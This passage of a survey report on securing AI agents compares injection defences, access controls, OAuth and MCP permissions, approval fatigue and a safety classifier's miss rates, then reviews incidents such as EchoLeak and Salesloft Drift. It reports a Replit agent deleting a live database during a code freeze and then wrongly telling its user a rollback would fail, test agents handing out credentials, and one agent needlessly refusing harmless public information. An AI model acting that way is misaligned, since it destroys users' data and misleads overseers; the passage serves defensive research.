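Ma and colleagues ran each test once, so small differences may be chance. The figures for Progent and DRIFT may also be too low. Both rely on a helper model to write the policy or plan, and to save money, the attacker practised against a cheaper helper than the one in the final test. The attacker could also look for better ways to get money sent to its account, but it couldn't switch to a different goal that the policy allowed. The experiment that Narisetty and colleagues proposed, in which the attacker works only through permitted calls, is therefore still missing.

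ROPE had the best balance of security and utility among the four access controls. It traces the source of important values in a call, such as the account to pay, and blocks the call if they came from untrusted text. No attack in the banking tasks succeeded against it on GPT-4o-mini. On AgentDyn, the agent completed 43% of tasks with ROPE, 47% without it, and less than 7% with Progent. Several of AutoDojo's designers built ROPE, so the rerun by Wang and colleagues is a useful check. ROPE reduced utility more in their rerun, from 27 completed tasks to 18, but it still cut successful attacks from 282 to 24.

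### How much the user leaves to outside text

Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user had decided in advance.

- In a fully specified task, the user names the action and all its details, as in "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street".
- Some tasks name the action but leave values open. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the amount and the payee are in the file.
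- Others leave the action itself open, for instance when the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

The table gives the success of revised attacks on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Fully specified | Values left open | Action left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| Protect AI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
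| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| ROPE | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

All three filters did worst when the user didn't specify the action. An instruction to send money looks out of place while the agent is changing an address, but it looks like any other item on a to-do list. The attacker may not need to write an instruction, because an agent that expects to find its task in the text can treat an ordinary-looking record as a task. A filter that blocked all such text would also block the user's list.

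The access controls don't follow this pattern. For many of the open-ended tasks, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read data, so the agent could not make the attacker's payment however the request was worded. But the same restriction would block a genuine payment on the user's list. The results cover only four open-ended tasks and 24 attack cases, so Progent's 8.3% is two successful attacks. With another model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, five of the 24 attacks succeeded against Progent.

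AgentDyn has 12 such tasks. The same ordering appeared in the GitHub and shopping tasks but not in the daily-life tasks, where the undefended agent followed most injections whatever the user had specified. Ma and colleagues suspect that the agent made similar tool calls for all three types of daily-life task and so came across the injections equally often.

These results suggest that companies could take a simple precaution by having users state the payee and amount in payment requests. If a user writes "pay Smith & Co. £1,200" instead of "pay the attached bill", a filter, a policy engine and the model itself can compare the document with the request. But the user then has to read the bill, which is part of the work the agent was supposed to save.

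### When the model already resists

Most of these models are well behind the current frontier. Li and colleagues chose older models for their main tests because developers have probably trained newer ones to resist the best-known injections. They acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models.

In AutoDojo's tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, the revised attack succeeded in about 7 of 389 cases without any defence. PIGuard reduced that to 3 and Progent to 2. But PIGuard also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 70% to 47%, and Progent reduced it to 63%. Either reduction is a lot to accept for stopping four or five attacks, unless each attack could do great damage.

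Filters' utility losses are less likely to disappear as models improve, because a filter raises the same false alarms whichever model runs the agent. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the strongest model in the study, PIGuard reduced completed tasks from 89% to 54%, and 8% of revised attacks still succeeded. A better model might write better policies for Progent, but the evidence is mixed. On AgentDyn, Progent completed 25% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% with GPT-4o, but it did no better with the newer Qwen3.5 than with GPT-4o.

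### The same policy in the prompt and in the program

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested one policy in two forms to separate failures caused by a bad policy from failures caused by a lack of enforcement. The program it describes, also called AIRGuard, checks each tool call before it runs. Under its central rule, text the agent reads can inform its work, but only the user's task, the organisation's policy or explicit consent can authorise an action. In the weaker form, the researchers put the policy in the agent's prompt and relied on the model to follow it.

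They used GPT-5.4-mini on 100 malicious tasks and 50 legitimate ones in coding, file management, finance, law and telecoms.

| | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22% | 86% |
| Policy in the prompt only | 17% | 86% |
| Policy enforced before each call | 4% | 75% |

The prompt stopped five more attacks than no defence, which could be chance. Enforcement stopped 13 more than the prompt but completed five or six fewer of the 50 legitimate tasks. This supports Baracaldo's case against "Pretty Please" enforcement. The comparison is imperfect because, besides enforcing the written policy, the full program keeps a record of earlier steps and estimates how risky an action is.

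How much enforcement interfered with legitimate work varied with the tasks. In a second benchmark, AgentTrap, attackers hide harmful steps in add-ons and helper scripts that an agent uses. AIRGuard cut attack success on this benchmark from 64% to 10% with GPT-5.3-codex, and the agent completed 94% of legitimate tasks with or without it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the first benchmark, AIRGuard stopped only 6 of 100 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and legitimate task completion fell from 90% to 72%.

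Qin and colleagues examined the 17 AgentTrap attacks that still succeeded against AIRGuard on the two GPT models. In 11 of them, the decisive action looked compatible with the user's task, and AIRGuard failed to detect that it was dangerous. AIRGuard limits the harm from such errors by using its risk estimate only to make decisions stricter.

### A model that always obeys the attacker

Anderson's panel wanted controls that would work even if the program they supervised was hostile. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, apply that standard to agents. They built 13 tasks and 12 tools, including some that change industrial settings, and tested text defences and several versions of a policy engine. They ran fixed attacks on two small real models, then simulated a fully compromised model that obeys every injected instruction and tries every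 attack in their collection.

They also scored the harm in each run as the severity of the worst unauthorised action, or zero if there was none. Each tool has a severity, from 3 for writing a file to 9 for changing a machine's settings, and sending out confidential data scores 10.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen2.5-7B | Legitimate tasks completed, Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success, simulated compromised model | Average harm, simulated compromised model |
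|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 99% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Marked text and a detector | 0% | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| List of allowed tools | 67% | 99% | 92% | 7.08 |
| Careful checks on values | 22% | 95% | 62% | 2.92 |
| Permissions tied to the task | 8% | 99% | 23% | 0.69 |
| Task permissions, marked text and a detector | 0% | 100% | 23% | 0.69 |

On the real model, the text defences stopped all 156 attacks without blocking legitimate work, while the best policy engine let through 8%. The attacks it missed all came from one task, in which the injection made the agent write a false report about pressure. The agent had permission to write the report, so no rule about tools or values could have prevented this, but the detector could spot the injection before the agent acted on it. However, the attacks were not revised to evade the detector, and AutoDojo's results suggest that some would have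 succeeded if they had been.

In the simulation, the order reverses, but partly by assumption. Marking and screening text can only influence what the model decides to do, and Aljumaily and colleagues defined the compromised model as one that obeys regardless. The simulation does test the policy engine's code, in four versions that a company could each describe as access control. Of 33 harmful variants of tool calls, a list of allowed tools admitted 27, a careless check on values admitted 18, a careful check admitted 6, and task-based permissions admitted 1.

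The smaller real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, made unauthorised calls in 40% of legitimate runs, even without an attack. Task-based permissions blocked those calls, a benefit that attack rates don't measure, and the share of tasks the model completed rose from 50% to 71%. The text defences reduced that share to 37%.

Human approval worked poorly on its own. The simulated reviewer caught nine in ten bad requests at first, then missed more as the workload and the number of repeated requests grew. With a reviewer but no policy engine, the compromised model always got a severe action approved eventually. Even without simulated reviewer fatigue, the model succeeded in 93% of runs because it could keep submitting requests. Automatically refusing every request after the first in a run reduced its success rate to 17%.

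With task-based permissions in place, asking a person to approve the most severe actions did not reduce harm further, because the policy engine had already blocked all the harmful ones. Review helped more with minor actions. Average harm fell from 0.69 to 0.26 when the system tracked whether the agent had read untrusted text and, once it had, asked for approval of every action that changed something. A person had to answer about one request for every two legitimate tasks. If the tracking failed completely, average harm returned to 0.69. Missing rules were more serious, raising average harm under task-based permissions to 1.62 when each rule was only 80% likely to be in place. The reviewer's behaviour and the severity scores are assumptions, so these figures are better for comparing designs than for predicting losses.

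### Attack success is not damage

For the compromised model, task-based permissions cut the attack success rate from 100% to 23%, a little over a fourfold reduction. Average harm fell further, by about fourteenfold, because the attacks that still succeeded were also less severe.

The other studies report only whether an attack worked. In AutoDojo's worked example, the agent pays 0.01 to the attacker's account and reveals the user's favourite food in the payment reference. This counts as one success, just as it would if the agent had emptied the account. AgentDyn and AutoDojo also give every agent the same accounts regardless of its defence, so they test how well a control prevents a bad action but not how much it limits the loss when prevention fails.

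A test like this would undervalue a spending limit. If the shop capped each refund at £40, a fraudulent refund within the cap would still count as a successful attack, so the cap would score no better than no defence.

To test containment directly, researchers could let the same attack succeed against agents with broad and narrow permissions and measure the damage in each case. Aljumaily and colleagues come closest to this, but their severity scores depend on which tool the agent uses, not on what it does with the tool. Writing a false pressure report scores 3 out of 10, the same as writing any other unauthorised file. If an engineer relied on that report to keep a machine running, the damage could be far greater than a score of 3 reflects.

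## How agents are given identities and permissions in real software

In the experiments above, researchers chose each agent's accounts and limits. In a company, those limits depend on how the agent signs in, what its developers' toolkit checks and what its users approve.

### From sign-in to a checked request

Web services already commonly use OAuth to let one program act for a person without giving it that person's password, such as when someone lets a new app read their calendar. The app receives a token, a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of what the holder may do. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting models to tools, uses OAuth for tools that agents reach over the web. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, so MCP's rules affect many agents.

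The Model Context Protocol standard sets out the steps in *Authorization* (July 2026 revision). Suppose Maria asks an agent to summarise a contract in her company's file store.

1. The agent's software requests the contract without a token. The file store refuses, and its reply states where to get a token and which permission the request needs, here `files:read`. OAuth calls such a permission a scope.
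2. The software opens Maria's browser at the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. Maria signs in and agrees to let the agent read her files.
3. The authorisation server returns a code, which the software exchanges for a token. The software must name the file store as the token's intended recipient. It must also present a secret it created earlier, so someone who intercepts the code can't use it.
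4. The software repeats its request with the token attached. The file store checks that the token is genuine, has not expired, was issued for the file store and covers reading. Only then does it release the contract.

The language model plays no part in these steps and has no need to see the token.

Scopes limit what a hijacked agent can do. If an injection in the contract tells the agent to delete Maria's files, the file store rejects the request because the token only allows reading. Naming the intended recipient in the token prevents a different misuse, in which a malicious calendar tool presents the token it got from Maria's agent to the file store. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a tool's server from passing on tokens it receives, so a server that needs another service has to obtain a separate token for it.

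Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but it does much less against a hijacked agent, which can act while the token is still valid. Many agents also hold a refresh token, which their software uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that refresh tokens are more important for agents than they were for ordinary apps, because agents may keep working across several systems long after the user's last action.

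Suppose the agent now tries to save its summary. The file store rejects the request because it lacks the `files:write` scope, and the software can ask Maria for a wider token. Under the Model Context Protocol rules, it should request the old scopes along with the new one to keep the permissions it still needs. This saves Maria from repeated prompts, but the agent's authority tends to grow over a long task. An agent that needed write access for one step can still have it when it later reads a hostile web page.

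The standard also leaves authorisation optional, and tools that run on the user's computer skip the procedure and take credentials from their local environment. If a server doesn't specify the required scopes for a request, the software requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to be minimal, but a developer can put any scope on it.

Scopes are also coarse. `files:read` might cover one contract or every file Maria can open, and a scope for issuing refunds usually sets no limit on the amount. A server may work out the necessary scopes from the details of each request, but its developer has to program that.

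### Whose rights the agent uses

A token is only as narrow as the rights behind it. Developers have three common ways to choose those rights.

| Arrangement | What a hijacked agent can reach | Who appears in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a person's own login | Everything that person can reach | The person, even for the agent's actions |
| The agent uses a shared service account | Everything the account covers | The account, but not the person who asked |
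| The agent has its own identity and acts for a named person | Only what both the agent and the person may reach | Both |

The first arrangement takes the least work, and personal assistants that run on their owner's computer often use it. The agent can then do whatever its owner can, so an administrator's agent can do much more harm than an intern's.

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. If fifty salespeople share an agent that uses one, and each may see only their own customers, the account still needs access to all fifty sets of customers. A salesperson can then ask the agent for a colleague's customers, and the database will allow the lookup because it checks only the account's permissions. This is the confused deputy problem again, and the only remaining protection is a filter or the model's judgement.

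The third arrangement avoids both problems, provided the receiving system checks the person's rights as well as the agent's. It also lets an administrator switch off the agent without locking out its user. SC Media recommends this arrangement and a named owner for each agent. OAuth comes close, since Maria's token records that she authorised a particular application. But an application may run many agents, and one agent may hand work to others. Surapani and colleagues argue that authority should shrink at each handover. They also argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, fall within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet these last three conditions.

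Some agents, such as one that reconciles accounts every night, don't act for a particular user. No user's rights can limit what such an agent does, so its own permissions have to be narrow enough to limit it.

### Filtering documents before the model reads them

A company that knows who is asking can also control what the model reads. An assistant that answers questions from internal documents usually searches them first and gives the model the most relevant passages. If the search program can read everything, a question about pay may bring the directors' salary file into the model's context. The company then depends on the model or an output guardrail to keep the figures from the person who asked.

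The search program can apply that person's rights instead. When the company builds its search index, it stores each passage with a list of the groups that may read the original document. When Maria asks a question, the program takes her identity from her token, looks up her groups and searches only the passages those groups may read. The model never receives the salary file, so Maria cannot extract it from the model however she words her question.

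The program has to filter out passages Maria isn't allowed to read before it ranks the results. If it picks the ten best first and then removes eight, she gets only two, even if dozens of permitted ones were further down the list. She could also infer from the gaps that restricted documents on the subject exist.

This kind of filtering depends on the permissions being current and correct. If the index copies permissions overnight, someone who leaves a project in the morning can still search its files that afternoon. Checking permissions in the original system at each search fixes this but is slower. A salary file accidentally shared with the whole company is a bigger problem, because an assistant will find it much more easily than a person browsing folders. Filtering by permissions also doesn't make the permitted documents safe to obey, since an injection in a file that Maria may read still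 reaches the model.

### What common toolkits check before a tool runs

Permission to use a document or service does not determine which values an agent may put in a tool call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) examined how three toolkits handle this: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. The audit traced specific versions of the public code from the model's request to the point where the tool runs.

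LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all limit which tools an agent can call, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are allowed. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the requested tool by name and run it with the values the model supplied. They may check that an account number is text, but not that it belongs to an approved recipient. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the available actions and use a key with limited permissions. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount and customer the model chose.

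Mellafe Zuvic does not call this a software vulnerability, because the toolkits leave the check to the developer, who can add one or require human approval. The audit therefore doesn't show how many companies run agents without such a check. It also covered only public code, so Stripe's remotely hosted server may check more. But a developer who accepts the defaults depends on the model to refuse unauthorised actions, and cheaper models often don't. In Mellafe Zuvic's companion tests, 12 low-cost models attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of cases on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models.

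The paper proposes a control called ScopeGate, a small policy engine between the model and its tools. In the demonstration, a shop's agent has a tool that changes the account into which the shop's income is paid. A fixed output stands in for a hijacked model and requests this call:

`update_payout_account(account="acct_ATTACKER_999")`

When LangChain handled the call normally, the mock account changed. Given the same call, ScopeGate first checked that the operator had listed the tool, which passed. It then checked whether the account was on the approved list. That list contained only `acct_MERCHANT_001`, so ScopeGate refused the call and the tool never ran.

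If the account had been approved, ScopeGate could have applied two more checks. Payments and refunds must be for a valid amount between zero and a ceiling. Some actions also need an idempotency key, a label that identifies a repeated request so that a retry doesn't pay somebody twice. By default, ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error.

The operator has to write the approved lists, and the model's output must not be able to change them. Otherwise, an injection that altered the payout account could also add the new account to the list. This is stricter than Progent, where a model drafts the policy.

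All 48 fixed attempts to bypass ScopeGate failed, including ones that used altered tool names, lookalike characters and malformed amounts. Mellafe Zuvic then gave another model 40 rounds to find a bypass and told it why each attempt had failed. The model produced 29 unauthorised calls, all of which ScopeGate refused. Nine other attempts were malformed, and the remaining two were legitimate calls that ScopeGate allowed.

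These results are encouraging for this job, but the same person designed the control and its tests. An earlier version had a bug that let through an amount that was not a number, which shows that deterministic code can have holes too. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a test, but a control that wrongly refused one legitimate call in five would still pass that test about one time in ten.

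The harder problem is harmful calls that the rules permit. ScopeGate checks each value against its own list or ceiling and keeps no running total, so any number of different payments just under the ceiling would pass. A fixed list would also be inadequate for the shop in the earlier kettle example, because the right card for a refund depends on the ticket. If the list contained every customer's card, the agent could still refund the wrong customer.

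### Agents that disclosed their own credentials

Checks on tool calls protect less if the agent hands its credentials to someone else. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) reports tests of this by Okta, an identity vendor. The tests used OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can read files, browse the web and run commands on its owner's computer.

In the simplest test, which involved no attacker, the researchers asked an agent to fill in an enquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. The agent put its passwords, an API key (a credential that programs use) and an access token for the code-hosting service GitHub into the email address field. In another test, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent a Wi-Fi password to an attacker because the user had earlier set the computer's password store to always allow such requests. A third agent supplied a refresh token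 for a Gmail account on request, then warned that the token should be revoked.

The most elaborate test assumed that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account the owner used to control the agent. The agent, running on Sonnet 4.6, agreed that it should not show a token in the chat, but the researchers got it to disclose the token indirectly.

Kirk and Daly describe individual demonstrations and give no failure rates. The form test used a small model built without the usual safeguards, and the Telegram test assumed the owner had given the agent full access to the computer. Okta also sells the controls the article recommends. The tests still show that these failures are possible, and that a model's caution can come too late or block harmless work. For example, one agent refused to explain how a token was stored until the researchers pointed out that the information was public.

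Withholding credentials from the model would have prevented the first failure. If a separate program keeps the credentials and attaches them to requests, as the agent's software does in the MCP procedure, the model has nothing to paste into a form. This works only if the agent can't read the stored credentials, and OpenClaw can store secrets in an unencrypted settings file that the agent can read. Withholding a tool may not help much if the agent can run commands. One of the test agents had no browser tool but reached the website with a command-line program.

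Short-lived credentials would have been less useful once leaked. An hour-old access token found on the pie website might already have expired. But an attacker waiting for the token would have had plenty of time to use it, and a refresh token can remain useful for much longer.

Neither measure would have stopped the attacker on Telegram from using the agent. Someone who controls an agent with access to a mailbox can ask it to read the mail without seeing the token. But withholding the token prevents the attacker from using the mailbox after the owner regains control of the agent. The agent had permission to look up the Wi-Fi password, so the owner could have prevented that leak only by removing the permission.

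Credentials can also appear in the data an agent is supposed to read. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into leaking credentials in phishing simulation* describes a laboratory test by the security company Varonis, in which an email agent forwarded mock cloud keys and database logins to an outside address. Hiding the agent's own credentials would not have prevented this. A rule against sending mail to unknown addresses would have, and a simple output guardrail might have too, since many cloud keys follow a fixed pattern it could detect.

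### Asking a person for permission

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. This works as strict access control only if the user reads the requests.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier company article put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they do refuse when a request is easier to judge or seems more important.

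Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid software testers. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a clear sign of approval fatigue. The testers were working in a test environment and had none of their own code to lose, so a careful engineer on a live system would probably do better. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a result that made human review look bad, because it was announcing a replacement for it.

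*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show the code in that file, but approving it allows all of that code to run. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents, and reported that approval rose over time while scrutiny declined. Approval would also rise if the agents' code improved.

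Users who tire of permission requests can also grant very broad permissions. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or turned off its permission requests for shell commands, according to Anthropic. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Almost half of command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a request. Many of those rules allowed any Python program to run, which in practice permits almost any action.

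Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide whether to approve an agent's actions. Participants considered the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. Most tools only let users approve or refuse an action. The researchers recommend that tools show more clearly whether an action can be undone, and let users specify whether they are refusing one command or a whole approach. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because a tired user may have stopped reading the requests.

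Ordinary users may not be the right people to write narrow permissions for agents. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or letting a model decide. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred.

### Letting a classifier decide

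Claude Code's auto mode gives most of these decisions to a model, and so combines the two kinds of control.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed rules first allow actions that can do little harm, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent's justifications and any text on a hostile web page from reaching the classifier directly. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

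The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at more length about anything the first flagged. Anthropic measured how often each version made mistakes.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

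Removing false alarms lets more dangerous actions through, as with a filter's threshold. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. A policy engine with a rule against overwriting history would not make this mistake, but it would also block the overwrite for users who wanted it.

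In the later study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers were so inattentive that they caught only six that it missed. Requiring both approvals would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943 of 1,053. Anthropic still recommends human review for important changes to live systems, where reviewers see fewer requests and have more reason to pay attention.

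Anthropic's other comparisons are less conclusive. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with simulated dangerous actions and helped Anthropic cut the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7%.

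Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on recent Claude models, and none succeeded in auto mode. The average success rate was only 0.09% even without permission checks, so auto mode had almost no room to lower it. The test was more informative for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where automatic review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model and did not revise them for each system, so a determined attacker might succeed more often than these figures suggest.

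Auto mode became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version made it the starting mode on every plan. Two of auto mode's rules are ordinary access control. A setting inside a project can't switch auto mode on, so a downloaded project can't determine how closely the software supervises the agent. Auto mode also suspends any permission broad enough to run arbitrary code, because the commands it allows would otherwise never reach the classifier.

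The authority that a control like this leaves open has to be measured separately from the number of attacks it stops. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures it by testing whether a defence would allow calls that no agent has made. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants to raise a scheduled rent payment after a notice from the landlord. Ajar tests whether the defence would allow that change, and also whether it would allow unneeded calls, such as redirecting the user's Spotify payment to a stranger. It then calculates the share of unneeded calls that the defence allows, weighted by the harm they could do. A harmless read counts as 1, and an irreversible payment to a stranger counts as 27.

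This almost directly measures the gap between granted and needed authority. An attack test misses that gap whenever the model ignores the injection, because the defence is then never tested. Sharma and colleagues tested five defences, including auto mode, Progent and CaMeL, and found that they left very different amounts of authority open. Two of them left almost the same amount open, but the slightly stricter one let the agent complete 37 percentage points more of its legitimate tasks. Tight permissions therefore don't have to make an agent less useful. The scores also changed with the model that made the decisions, and when the researchers repeated the same questions. An agent's permissions can therefore differ between runs if a model helps decide them.

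## What failed and what limited the damage in reported incidents

Incident reports describe what agents and intruders did with the access they had, whereas tests such as Ajar measure what a control would allow. The published accounts of four cases from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to compare whose identity the software used, what that identity could reach, which instruction or filter was supposed to prevent the harm, what failed first and what stopped the loss. It is harder to say which control would have changed the outcome, because nobody can rerun an incident.

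### EchoLeak: a filter missed one email

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers office workers' questions from their own documents and messages. In January 2025, the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw, which it named EchoLeak. An outsider could steal such data by sending a single email, and the recipient didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft finished its fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation", in which text from outside the company leads the model to use data that the text's author has no right to see.

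Copilot worked with the access rights of the employee it was serving. Those rights were not excessive in the usual sense, since employees need to read their own mail, but together they covered a lot of data. United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) reports that the attack evaded Microsoft's prompt filter, a classifier built to detect injections. It then got around an output control, link redaction, which removes links that could carry data out. The classifier's failure fits Biswas's finding that detectors often miss instructions planted in ordinary documents. The failure of link redaction is more surprising, because that control only has to recognise a link, regardless of the attacker's intentions. It evidently didn't cover every way of getting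 data out, so a fixed rule on output can have gaps too.

No control inside the product is known to have stopped an attack of this kind. As far as anyone knows, there was no loss, because researchers found and reported the flaw. RedGem's *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence of malicious use, and customers got the fix without having to do anything. If a criminal had found the flaw first, each email could have exposed only what the employee who received it had permission to read, but the criminal could then have emailed that employee's colleagues.

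Willison, in a post with the same title as Ravia's report, describes EchoLeak as another case of the lethal trifecta, similar to attacks he had already seen in a dozen products. Narrowing what Copilot could read would have reduced the possible loss, but also made it less useful. Restricting where it could send data would have reduced its usefulness less. If Copilot's answers could have contacted only addresses on a short approved list, the email could still have misled the model, but the attacker would not have received the data. A rule like the one in FIDES, which lets data go only to people who may read it, would have had the same effect. An employee could still have asked Copilot to compare a supplier's email with a confidential contract, because the answer would go only to that employee.

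### Replit: an instruction was the only barrier

In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was running a 12-day experiment with Replit's coding agent, which builds software from plain-language requests. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent had also ignored an instruction to show him all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025).

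Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post reproduced by NDTV that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, which he said "should never be possible". Developers normally build and test on a separate development copy, where mistakes don't affect the live data. Replit's agent had write access to the live data, so the freeze depended entirely on the model obeying it, which Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement.

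Recovering the data limited the damage. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work. But he recovered the data manually, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, a rollback includes database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

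The same caution applies to the agent's explanation that it had "panicked", which many headlines repeated. A language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation, but that explanation is poor evidence of the cause.

Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving rollback and adding a planning-only mode. Masad wrote that the separation would prevent such a deletion "categorically", which is fair for this failure because an agent with no route to the live database can't delete it. The separation does less when an agent's task is to change live data. In that case, the database could let the agent add and edit records but require a person's approval for deletions. In planning-only mode, "change nothing" is a limit on the agent's tools rather than a request, which is what Lemkin had wanted from the freeze.

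A model that reviews each action, like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, might have caught the deletion. Separating the databases is more reliable and doesn't require a model to interpret what the user agreed to.

### Salesloft Drift: thieves with valid tokens

The sales software company Salesloft makes Drift, which includes an AI chat agent for corporate websites. Many customers had used OAuth tokens to connect Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole those tokens. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruders used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers knew of over 700 organisations that might be affected,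 according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

The thieves sent their requests straight to Salesforce with valid tokens, and Google found that they had not exploited any flaw in the Salesforce platform (Krebs on Security, 2025). They did not need to fool a model, and a filter on the chat agent's conversations would not have inspected those requests. Authentication failed because Salesforce could not tell the thieves from Drift.

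How much the thieves could take depended on what the tokens were authorised to access. According to CyberInsider, the tokens opened records of users, accounts, support cases and sales opportunities, and the thieves searched those records for passwords and cloud keys. Because the records contained credentials, and any that still worked could open another system, someone who reviewed only the integration's Salesforce permissions would have underestimated the possible loss.

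Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* describes how Google, Salesforce and Salesloft ended the access by revoking the tokens and disabling or removing the integrations. Salesloft first asked customers on 20 August to reconnect Drift, which cancels the old tokens. Most of the known theft was over by then, so revocation mainly prevented further losses.

Several access controls could have reduced the damage sooner:

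- Narrower tokens would have helped most where a company used Drift only to record new sales enquiries. That job requires permission to add a contact, but hardly to read old support cases.
- Salesforce customers could have capped how many records one integration may export in a day. A chat agent looks up a few records at a time, while the thieves copied large volumes.
- A token that works only from Salesloft's own servers would have been of little use to a thief elsewhere.
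- Shorter token lifetimes would have helped less, because the thieves also took refresh tokens.

The stolen tokens also worked for Drift's email integration, but the thieves reached only a small number of Google mailboxes, all of which their owners had connected to it. This suggests that narrow access grants do limit losses.

Salesloft held tokens for hundreds of organisations, so one break-in exposed all of them at once. Each customer could limit its own loss by choosing permissions well, but that would not have capped the total loss across customers.

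### Hugging Face: agents got out of a sandbox

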